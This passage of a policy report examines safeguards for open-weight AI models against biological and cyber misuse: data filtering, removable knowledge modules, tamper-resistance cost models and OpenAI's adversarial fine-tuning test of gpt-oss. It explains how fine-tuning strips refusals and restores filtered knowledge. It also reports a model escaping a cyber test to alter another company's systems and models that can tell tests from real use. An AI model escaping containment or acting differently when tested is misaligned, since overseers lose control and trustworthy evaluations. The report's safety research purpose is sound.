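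The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, so the computation required is not a serious objection to the method.

The team compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter removed every document that failed the keyword check, without using the classifier. This cut about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the smaller, higher-quality set used last in training. The weak filter used the classifier on that last set only and removed about 5% of it.

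Both versions of the filter were designed to remove too much rather than too little. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier catches 98% of the text it is meant to catch, but only 44% of the text it flags is of that kind. O'Brien's team expects better engineering to fix this.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. The team stopped training there because the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP biology questions by then. These models are weak by current standards, and they never had the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

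WMDP turned out to be easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore made two stricter tests. One leaves out the questions that three other models could guess from the answer options alone. The other hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

On the test with hidden options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but slightly higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals when the subject comes up. Filtering did not measurably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading outside biology.

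Filtering made a bigger difference when the team tampered with the models. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training had lasted. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models no dangerous biology.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning probably has the hardware and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data.

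That condition may be the real obstacle. WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien's team thinks that good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. WMDP is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which may be harder to assemble. But the filter worked mainly on public web text, so much of what it removed is still online for anyone who can find it and tell which parts are reliable. Nobody yet knows how good an attacker's data would have to be.

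The team also tried teaching models false biology, hoping this would make the truth harder to learn. It gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### When the user supplies the missing facts

A model can use a fact in its prompt even if that fact isn't in its weights. O'Brien's team tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. When given the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. A model with a search tool could find such text itself.

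Unlike filtering, circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract. Models with both safeguards held up best across the attacks, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test.

The longer 2025 version of *Deep Ignorance* argues that if information is easy to find, the model adds little uplift, because a person could search for it without the model. This is right when the answer is in a single abstract, but less convincing when someone has to collect twenty papers, work out which ones disagree and apply them to a failed experiment. All the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial had internet access, and very few of them could use it to complete the work. A filtered frontier model would still be excellent at reading and explaining papers, and O'Brien's models were too weak to show how much that would help.

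Filtering also has little effect on what a model is willing to do. O'Brien's team attacked some models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found that these models were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. The team suspects that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or obedience. A filtered model may therefore still try to help with a weapon but do it badly.

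### How removable modules work

Data filtering withholds dangerous knowledge from all of a model's users, including vaccine researchers. A developer that wanted one version with advanced virology and one without would have to train two models, which is extremely expensive for frontier models. Removable modules are meant to provide both versions from one training run.

In December 2025, Shilov's team, most of them connected with Anthropic, published a forerunner called selective gradient masking. A gradient is the set of adjustments to the weights computed from a training example. The team reserved a small part of the network for an unwanted subject. When the model trained on text labelled as that subject, they cancelled the adjustments to all other weights, so only the reserved part learned. When it trained on text labelled as general, they switched the reserved part off, so the rest learned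 to work without it. Training on text without a clear label could change the whole network. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

They tried this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. For a given level of general knowledge, the model kept less biology than models trained on filtered data, but it learned general knowledge about 6% less efficiently. The team then measured how much biology text each model needed to predict biology as well as an ordinary model.

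| Method | Biology text needed for full recovery |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Removal therefore lasted about seven times as long as unlearning. It was no more durable than the broader filter, but it didn't require the developer to discard material on medicine and chemistry.

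In July 2026 the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a larger version of the idea, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add groups of extra neurons to every layer of the network, with one group, or module, for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the part of a layer that GRAM changes computes

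output = C(h) + m₁M₁(h) + m₂M₂(h) + m₃M₃(h) + m₄M₄(h)

where h is the signal entering the layer, C is the general-purpose core, and M₁ to M₄ are the modules. Each m is a switch that is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. Four switches with two positions each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations, from a core with no modules to a model with all four.

The labels on the training data decide which part learns:

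- When the model reads text labelled as virology, the core and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns only some of the time. Freezing the core more often isolates the subject better, but leaves the model worse at virology even with the module on.
- When the model reads general text, the core always learns. GRAM sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the core gets used to working with or without one.

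A developer could then delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest, while giving vetted scientists access to the full model on its own servers. Roland's team mentions open-weight releases only briefly, because its main aim was to let a closed provider give different customers different abilities.

### What GRAM has achieved so far

Roland's team measured how well each model predicted text on a subject, using a score called the compute ratio:

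compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well ÷ the ordinary model's full training

A score of 1 means the model performs as well as an ordinary one. At 0.5, it performs only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. A good safeguard would keep the score close to 1 on general text and push it towards 0 on the removed subject.

The first experiment used children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. With the deadlines module off and one other module on, GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines. A model never trained on those stories scored 0.65. Neither score is close to 0 because learning to write about aliens, for example, teaches a model most of what it needs to write about deadlines.

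In the second, more realistic experiment, the team trained models with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language. Each sensitive subject had only about 40 million tokens of training data, compared with 16 billion for everything else. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering the data did, and general performance stayed near that of an ordinary model. Several modules also worked well when switched on together, although the model had rarely if ever been trained that way.

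The team compared this with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be uncertain about a subject. MaxEnt looked effective at first, but fine-tuning restored most of the model's ability in that subject. GRAM resisted the same attack about as well as filtering did.

However, the attack was very mild, using about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien's team used against its filtered models. It showed that the unlearned model still had the knowledge, but not that GRAM would stop a serious attacker. Roland and colleagues say that someone with much more data or computing power should expect to recover part of a removed subject, even from a filtered model.

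GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when the labels were incomplete. A filter can't remove a virology paper that nobody has labelled as virology, and labelling a frontier training set accurately would be very hard. When the team removed the labels from half of the data, filtering treated the unlabelled text as general. So did a similar method based on LoRA, which adds small trainable parts to a finished model. Both scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to have removed, while GRAM scored 0.60.

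GRAM keeps all its modules on when training on unlabelled text. Roland's team thinks that a module already specialised in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from an unlabelled virology paper, so deleting the module removes that knowledge too. Shilov's team saw a similar effect. But labels were missing at random in the GRAM experiment, and real labelling mistakes won't be random. For example, a classifier might repeatedly miss papers in a certain language or papers that describe dangerous work in harmless terms. Roland's team says it still wants to study such errors.

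With complete labels, LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment. This may matter to an open-weight developer because the LoRA method starts with a filtered model and adds the sensitive subjects afterwards, so the developer could publish the filtered model and keep the additions private. Roland's team cautions that LoRA may work less well when there is more sensitive material to learn.

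The third experiment tested seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, those without virology fell further behind ordinary models of the same size. Small models probably gain most of their skill at any subject from learning how language works in general, so they lose little when one subject is removed. Larger models learn more that is specific to virology, which the safeguard removes.

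Removal improves with scale only relative to the full model, though, and the larger models were still better at the removed subject in absolute terms. To illustrate with invented numbers, a small model might score 40 on virology with its module and 30 without it, while a large one scores 80 and 50. The gap grows from 10 points to 30, but the large model without its module still beats the complete small one. An attacker could use whatever ability remains, so a frontier model might still be dangerous without its virology module, however large the gap.

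The evidence from the largest models is also thin. The team trained only one model of each kind at each size, 2 and 5 billion weights, and frontier models are far larger. Nobody knows yet whether the separation would survive instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. That training could spread a subject through the network or strengthen the separation. GRAM has been tested only on predicting text, not on practical tasks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company hasn't applied GRAM to any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

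### Rebuilding missing knowledge from related science

A filter can remove papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, but removing all the underlying genetics, chemistry and medicine would ruin the model for ordinary science. A strong model might work out some of the missing material from what remains.

Evo 2 is an open-weight genome model, which handles DNA sequences much as a language model handles text. Its developers deliberately excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning could restore the excluded knowledge in some cases, though this was harder across greater evolutionary distances. It also found that the released model already contained some relevant information,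 presumably from material the filter had allowed.

Evo 2 has no unfiltered version to compare it with, so it's hard to say how much the exclusion achieved. Maiwald's team, which included researchers from AISI and Oxford, avoided this problem by training protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences, both with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, especially when the models were larger, and left their other abilities almost unchanged.

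The filtered models still got better at viral proteins as they got larger, even though they were never trained on any. On a test of predicting what mutations do, they gained about 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered models did (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). GRAM showed the same pattern, with the gap widening as ability grew.

The experiments also gave mixed evidence on whether a model can rebuild what the filter removed. Further training on permitted, non-viral data recovered part of the lost ability. But when the team removed only some families of virus, the models performed worse mainly on those families, so they had not easily generalized to them from the others. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for proposals to control access to the most sensitive data.

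A modest amount of training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the models' lost performance. Most of the relevant sequences are already public, so a shortage of good data would hinder an attacker much less here than it might with a language model. The tests measured how well the models handle viral proteins in general, not whether anyone could use the models to cause harm.

These results are hard to extend to frontier language models, because a protein model learns patterns in sequences, while a language model can also reason from textbook knowledge. With a good grasp of molecular biology, a language model could probably infer many general principles that a filter had removed. It would have more trouble inferring experimental findings, because the rest of its training data may not imply them. Filtering is therefore likely to work best on specific findings and practical laboratory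 details, and worst on principles that the model could derive from other material.

A developer could respond by filtering more broadly, but the Wikipedia experiment suggests that this adds little protection. Removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology raised the amount of text needed for recovery by only about 8%. Roland and colleagues suggest that some dangerous subjects may be so closely tied to useful ones that filtering would be ineffective, because every gain in safety would reduce ordinary ability too much.

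### Cyber skill and ordinary programming

This problem looks worse for cyberattacks than for biology. *Deep Ignorance* covers only biology. GRAM had a cybersecurity module, but the team trained it on research papers. Deleting it made the model worse at predicting such papers, but this does not show that the model couldn't break into a network.

Hacking and programming require many of the same skills. A model can learn much of what AISI's short cyber tasks tested from ordinary programming, since programmers spend much of their time looking for mistakes and reading other people's code. A developer could filter hacking tutorials and ready-made exploits from the training data. But removing everything that teaches a model to recognise a bug would make it a poor programming assistant that few people would want to download.

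GRAM's success with Lisp doesn't solve this. A program can easily recognise Lisp, and software in other languages doesn't depend on Lisp. Safe and dangerous code are harder to separate, because the same example can show how to fix a flaw and how to exploit it.

Attackers can also supply the missing facts more easily. When GLM-5.3 turned Mozilla's published fixes into working exploits, each fix pointed to the flaw. Filtering the training data could not have withheld these fixes from the model, because it was trained before they existed. The model needed general coding skill and a document that anyone could give it, much like the filtered models that answered biology questions when given an abstract.

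A cyber filter might still be useful against beginners who want a model to explain an attack from start to finish. It would do less against criminals who already have tools such as ARTEX and need a model mainly to operate them. Hacking is probably the best example of the entanglement that worries Roland's team. So even if filtering or GRAM worked well for biology, the cyber argument against releasing frontier models would remain largely unanswered.

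### Every developer has to do it

Filtering a model's training data achieves little if an attacker can download an unfiltered model that is nearly as good. The risk depends on the most capable model without the safeguard, however many others have it. Developers also have to filter the data before or during training, so they can't add this safeguard to a finished model without training it again.

Shilov and colleagues name OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that say they already filter training data. The 2025 version of *Deep Ignorance* says that none of the frontier developers who had mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they checked the result. Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether a company has removed a few weapons manuals or most of advanced virology.

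Results from the leading open-weight models suggest that thorough filtering is not yet normal. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best closed models on biology tasks, which would be surprising if Z.ai had removed most of the relevant science from the training data. But Z.ai may have filtered out a narrower set of material that those tasks don't cover.

Filtering takes little computing, but a company that removes advanced virology from its training data may lose biologists to a competitor that leaves it in. The competitor's model will also look better on biology benchmarks. GRAM would let the company keep those customers by offering them the full model on its own servers, but they would lose the privacy and independence that made them want open weights. If the company gave them the complete weights instead, a single leak would undo the safeguard.

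A skilled team could also teach a filtered model the missing subject and publish the result, just as people already publish models that no longer refuse. Others could then use that model without collecting the data or doing the training themselves. Universal adoption would therefore have to cover the people who modify models, many of whom are anonymous, as well as the companies that first release them.

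## What it would take for a safeguard to hold, and how to test it

Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. Whether one holds therefore depends on who attacks it and how long it has to last. A workable definition is that a safeguard holds if its circumvention cost stays above a specified attacker's budget for a specified number of years. Circumvention cost is the cost of restoring enough of a blocked ability to give a would-be attacker meaningful help.

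Computing gets cheaper, so a safeguard that is expensive to break today will be less expensive to break next year. Let C be today's circumvention cost, B the attacker's budget, r the factor by which costs fall each year and T the number of years. The safeguard holds if

C > B × r^T

Researchers can measure C only roughly, because a blocked ability comes back gradually during tampering and someone has to decide how much of it counts as meaningful help. r is a forecast, and B is a decision about whom the safeguard has to stop.

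### How high the cost has to be

A rough model from July 2026 extends this to AI models of different sizes:

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)^k

N is the number of weights in the model of interest, and C₀ is the known cost of tampering with a model that has N₀ weights. The exponent k describes how quickly the cost grows with size. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to tamper with if k is 1, a hundred times as much if k is 2, and about three times as much if k is 0.5. The exponent should be roughly 1 if large and small models need the same amount of text to recover an ability, since the cost of training on each word rises in proportion to the model's size.

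The calculation starts from about $200 of computing for a model with 7 billion weights, the figure from the data-filtering experiment *Deep Ignorance*. Better hardware makes computing about 1.4 times cheaper each year. Epoch AI also estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance about threefold a year, so the cost of reaching that performance falls about 4.2-fold a year (1.4 × 3).

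Suppose the attacker has $10,000 and defenders want three years to prepare. With hardware progress alone, breaking the safeguard today must cost $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000. With both kinds of progress, it must cost $10,000 × 4.2³, or about $740,000. The exponents below would raise the cost from $200 to those levels.

| Size of model | k needed if costs fall 1.4 times a year | k needed if costs fall 4.2 times a year |
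|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion weights | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 7 trillion weights | 0.7 | 1.2 |

For a model with 7 billion weights, no value of k helps, because the model is no larger than the starting point. The safeguard itself would have to be about 140 or 3,700 times as expensive to remove.

These sums are right, but the starting figure of $200 is probably too high. Maiwald and colleagues calculated that one attack on the filtered model takes close to ten hours on a single high-end chip, or about $50. The original team ran four such attacks, which would cost about $170 at the same price, so the $200 may cover all of them. Starting from $50, the exponents needed at 700 billion weights rise to 1.4 and 2.1. In an October 2026 test of the same models, Rosati and colleagues also found that filtering's apparent advantage could disappear or reverse, depending on the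 attack.

These figures exclude the cost of data. O'Brien's team thought that good data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars, and $30,000 would meet the lower target by itself, whatever the model's size. But an attacker who has assembled the data once can reuse it on the next filtered model or give it away.

The type of safeguard can also matter more than the size of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200. Undoing the safeguard on the filtered model cost about the same, though that model was a tenth of the size.

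### What researchers have measured about size

In January, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, 2026) reported that filtered models "scale worse" on the removed subject, meaning that they gain less from extra computing than ordinary models do. It was therefore too sweeping to claim, alongside the July calculation, that nobody had published any measurement of how tamper resistance changes with a model's size.

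In the GRAM experiments on removable modules, also published in July, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion weights, on the removed subjects. Larger models regained less of the missing ability, relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But every attack used the same half a million tokens, while the larger models had originally trained on much more data. The result shows that a small, fixed attack achieves less against a larger model. It doesn't show how much fine-tuning a successful attack would need, so it can't supply a value for k.

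In October, Maiwald's team measured how much computing it takes to restore what filtering removed, though for protein models. They trained each filtered model on the missing viral proteins until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The values of k below follow from their results.

| Models compared | Increase in computing needed | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million and 650 million weights | 9 to 16 times | 1.5 to 1.9 |
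| 650 million and 3 billion weights | 3 to 6 times | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| 150 million and 3 billion weights | 32 to 83 times | 1.2 to 1.5 |

The ranges are wide because the team checked each model only at intervals, and the largest only four times. The team had expected larger models to need less data because they learn faster. The larger models did improve more with each training step, but filtering had also left them further behind, so they needed more data overall. Even so, recovery at 3 billion weights cost only $47 to $79.

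If the overall range of 1.2 to 1.5 also applied to language models, restoring a filtered model with 700 billion weights would cost roughly $41,000 to $180,000, based on a cost of $200 at 7 billion. That would meet the $27,000 target but not the $740,000 one. If the step from 650 million to 3 billion weights is a better guide, the cost would be about $6,000 to $41,000, which might miss both targets.

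This is a long way to extrapolate from small protein models, and the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. The measurements weaken the argument that larger models must be easier to restore, but they don't show the steep growth that would protect a model with 70 billion weights.

### One person can remove it for everyone

The biggest weakness in treating circumvention cost as a barrier is that only one person has to pay to remove the safeguard. That person can publish the altered model, and everyone else can download it for free. The calculation so far assumes instead that each attacker has to pay.

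Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Ordinary users don't change a model's weights, but they can run a copy whose safeguards a professional team has already removed. Removing the safeguards therefore has to cost enough to deter everyone who is able and willing to publish an altered model, and few of those people need be terrorists. Setting the budget at $10,000 because a lone terrorist has that much doesn't account for the rest of them. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release of gpt-oss. Most of the people who made them presumably just dislike refusals.

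Fewer hobbyists may want to teach virology to a filtered model. But a vaccine laboratory would have a good reason to do it, and might share the improved model with colleagues or publish it alongside a paper.

Making a safeguard more expensive to remove can still help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 teams can afford to remove it, and each has a 1% chance per year of doing so and publishing the result. The chance that at least one does so within three years is 95%. If only ten teams can afford it, the chance falls to 26%. The higher cost reduces the number of people who could publish an altered model, but it does nothing to stop others from using that model once it is published.

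A professional team's budget would be a more suitable test. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing. For restoring a model to still cost more than $1 million in three years, it must cost about $2.7 million today at the slower rate of decline, or $74 million at the faster one. If k is 1, restoring a filtered model with 700 billion weights costs only $20,000, so the safeguard would have to be about 140 or 3,700 times stronger. These factors are the same as for the small model and the $10,000 attacker because the model size and the budget are both a hundred times larger.

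Data filtering withstood attack more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards. By this estimate, a breakthrough would have to equal at least two more advances of that size, compounded, or between three and four if the cost of circumvention falls at the faster rate. Smaller improvements add little time. Doubling that cost adds about two years at the slower rate and just under six months at the faster one.

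### Other assumptions in the calculation

A safeguard cannot cost an attacker more than it would cost to train an equally good model from scratch, because the attacker would train one instead of removing the safeguard. Evo 2, a genome model with 40 billion weights, cost an estimated $10 million to train, so no safeguard on it could meet the $74 million target.

This ceiling also falls over time. If the cost of training a model like Evo 2 fell by a factor of 4.2 each year, it would drop below $100,000 in a little over three years and below $10,000 in just under five. With hardware progress alone, reaching $100,000 would take almost fourteen years. The practical ceiling may already be lower than the full training cost, since an attacker needs only the part of what the model learned that is relevant to an attack.

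The faster rate applies better to retraining than to tampering. Epoch's threefold estimate is for reaching a given level of performance, usually with a new and more efficient model. Someone who wants to restore an ability to a particular model released in 2026 must work with its size and design, although fine-tuning methods may improve. An attacker who would accept any model with that ability would benefit from the full decline.

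The measured effort needed to restore what the filter removed also depends on proxy tests, which were multiple-choice questions for O'Brien's models and the prediction of viral proteins for Maiwald's. Restoring real help with a weapon could take more effort, because such help requires more than a good score, or less if an attacker needs only part of what was removed. Maiwald and colleagues say that nobody has yet built a benchmark that links scores like theirs to biological risk.

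Finally, the dollar figures don't account for skill, which is probably a real obstacle for many people today. Someone who has never trained a model can't expect a $200 fine-tuning run to work. But AI companies are trying hard to build agents that can do machine-learning research, and such an agent could run the fine-tuning for a novice. As agents improve, novices will be able to make up for their lack of skill by paying a little more for computing.

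### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, and its assessment of the larger one is still the best public example of a worst-case test before an open-weight release. Eric Wallace and his colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and the ability to collect specialised data. The attacker had the budget for a great deal of fine-tuning but couldn't have trained a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

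According to the model card, OpenAI wanted to answer two questions. The first was whether such an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cyber. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. This second question is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools.

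Wallace's team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. For biology, the team then taught it to use a web browser and trained it on specialised material, some of which a novice could not have put together. For cyber, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

They compared the altered model with three leading open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent what someone might get by evading its safeguards. Some tests also had scores from human experts.

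The altered model improved substantially after the biology training, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was still well behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

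The cyber training made almost no difference. The altered model's gain on professional-level competition problems was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. All the models, including o3, scored zero on five simulated networks unless the testers gave them hints. Wallace's team estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each professional problem to solve 75% of them. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking and came from mismanaging its time, guessing, or giving up on promising approaches.

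OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology-related data in the model's original training. The team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that hadn't had this reduction, and found no effect, so halving the data on a subject is evidently very different from removing all of it.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model had not reached "High" in either field. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and their findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

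Much of this design is worth copying. The team specified the attacker, tested the altered model and compared the results with what people could already download. They didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also said they might have underestimated the model in absolute terms, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they never tried restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

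But gpt-oss passed only because of its limited ability, since its refusals disappeared at the first step.

Özcan and colleagues object that the test relied on "a moving target", was tied to OpenAI's own framework and lacked external oversight. The first criticism is the most serious, because when a developer compares each release with the best existing open-weight model, the standard gets easier to meet as models improve. If five releases in a row were each four points better than the last, each would look like a small addition, but the fifth would be twenty points above the starting point. Wallace's team saw the problem and warned developers to consider absolute risk as well.

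The result is also dated. No model in the test could complete a simulated network without hints. Since then, GLM-5.2 has kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for part of AISI's simulated attack on a company. In biology, OpenAI was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as "High" when it tested gpt-oss, and open-weight models have had more than a year to catch up. Wallace and colleagues wrote at the time that even small open-weight models might reach "High" if progress continued, and that safe releases would then probably need new approaches, including ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

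### What current tests leave out

In March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model Casper and colleagues knew of whose developer had reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats such testing as a requirement for any worst-case assessment.

Casper's team also found that researchers measure attacks in different units, including training steps, tokens, computing and effort, which makes it hard to work out what resources an attacker would need. Results can also vary greatly with the attack's settings and data. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, partly addresses these problems, but mainly for small models. Most studies test only fine-tuning, and researchers have rarely tried other ways of altering a model on those built to resist tampering.

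Search is an even larger gap. A filtered model can use a scientific paper that someone gives it, as O'Brien's team showed with short abstracts. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject is worse at using a search engine for complex tasks than one that has it. They think this is plausible because human experts search better than beginners. If the difference is large, filtering could be valuable even with the whole internet available, but if it is small, an attacker may not need to tamper with the model at all. Casper and colleagues also say that no tamper-resistant safeguard yet deals with models that search and use tools.

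Tests can mislead. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might perform differently in each. Casper's team worries that, without common tests, developers could build superficial safeguards that do well only on the tests they chose.

### A test programme

A better programme would begin with pairs of models trained the same way, except that only one model in each pair has the safeguard. Pairs with 7, 70 and 700 billion weights would let researchers estimate k at the sizes that matter. Training the largest pair would be extremely expensive, but removable modules would reduce the cost, because one training run produces a model that can be tested with and without its knowledge of the sensitive subject. Very few organisations could train models of this size, so the programme would need the cooperation of at least one large developer.

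Several independent teams should then try to break the safeguard. They should have full access to the weights and be paid by someone other than the developer, with a bonus for success. Each team would have a fixed budget, perhaps $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, to cover data, labour and computing. The reported result should be the lowest cost of a successful attack in dollars, because a number of training steps is of little use to a government deciding which attackers to worry about.

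The teams should be free to use AI agents, and the altered models should have search and other tools. One team could consist of people with no training in machine learning who rely on agents for the technical work, which would show how much of the skill barrier remains. Testers should also test the unaltered safeguarded model with search. These tests would require harmless stand-ins for dangerous subjects, and the organisers should keep the altered models private and publish the costs but not the methods.

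The biology programme also needs a trial with people. Like the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, it could use a harmless virus. Participants would be randomly assigned to three groups:

- the internet alone
- the internet and the safeguarded model after the most successful attack
- the internet and the unprotected model

The trial would have to be much larger than Hong's. If about 6.6% of the internet group succeed, as in 2025, a standard calculation shows that each group would need roughly 300 to 400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In total, about a thousand people would need laboratory space for weeks. A cheaper trial could use more experienced participants or easier tasks, but its results would be weaker evidence of whether novices can complete the whole job.

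Most of this is easier for cyber. AISI already runs models against simulated networks, so testers could measure how far a safeguarded model gets through them after tampering. They should also include ordinary programming tasks, because a cyber safeguard that ruins a coding assistant won't be commercially viable.

The organisers should set the pass and fail levels before testing starts, because otherwise a developer that wants to release its model can describe almost any result as marginal. A safeguard might pass at $1 million, for example, if no team closed more than a quarter of the gap between the safeguarded and unprotected models, and if the human trial ruled out more than a small advantage over using the internet alone. The exact levels depend on how much risk is acceptable, so a government or standards body should choose them rather than the developer.

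| Result | What it would change |
|---|---|
| No team restores much ability for $1 million, and k is above 1 | The case against frontier releases loses much of its third premise for models with this safeguard |
| A $10,000 attack works on the largest model | Developers should assess the safeguarded model as if it were unprotected |
| The safeguarded model does nearly as well as the unprotected one once it can search | Filtering adds little protection, however hard it is to undo |
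| People do no better with the unprotected model than with the internet alone | The safeguard isn't yet needed for this subject, and the second premise is weaker |

The first result should make someone like Mowshowitz, who thinks no safeguard can work, reconsider. The second and third should make developers who cite filtering as a reason to release their models reconsider. The fourth would help supporters of open weights most, though it would apply only to the models and participants in the trial. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a developer makes a material change to a model's training or its use of tools. Testers should also retest models that are already public, because new attacks also work on weights released earlier.

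Failing a test is stronger evidence about a safeguard than passing one. A team that breaks a safeguard for $10,000 proves that it can be done for that amount, whereas 30 teams that can't break it show only that their own methods didn't work. Even if those 30 attempts were independent and typical of what attackers would try, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%. If it were only 1%, a hundred further attempts after release would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success, which the attacker could then publish. Real teams also read the same papers and tend to try similar things, so 30 failures may amount to far fewer independent ones. More teams, larger budgets and more time would make a pass more convincing, but the attackers who matter may use a method nobody had thought of at the time of the test.

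## Limits on who releases, hosts and downloads the weights

If developers can't build strong enough safeguards into the weights, governments could try to control who gets dangerous models. In July 2024 the US government decided not to do so yet. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended monitoring the risks, along with the lag between closed and open models, and preparing to act if the risks grew. It also warned that the evidence might arrive only after someone had built or released a dangerous model.

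Epoch AI estimated that lag at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. AISI now estimates 4 to 7 months for cyber skills, so the case for acting is stronger than when NTIA wrote its report. The possible measures apply to different people at different times.

| Measure | Whom it binds | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Chip suppliers and data centres | Before training |
| Limits on distillation | Customers of closed models | During training |
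| Mandatory testing | Developers within the law's reach | Before release |
| Export licences | Developers in one country | Before the weights go abroad |
| Tiered release | The developer and its approved users | At release |
| Hosting rules | Sites that share models and clouds that run them | After release |
| Bans on business use | Companies in one country | After release |

### Testing and tiered release

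A mandatory test lets a regulator act while it can still stop a model's release. The US government has a voluntary review programme for new models, but according to MacCarthy it apparently leaves out open-weight ones. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark models. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, had escaped from a cyber test and altered another company's systems. Meta can switch that model off, but it plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which nobody could then recall. Version 1.2 could still get less official scrutiny than 1.1.

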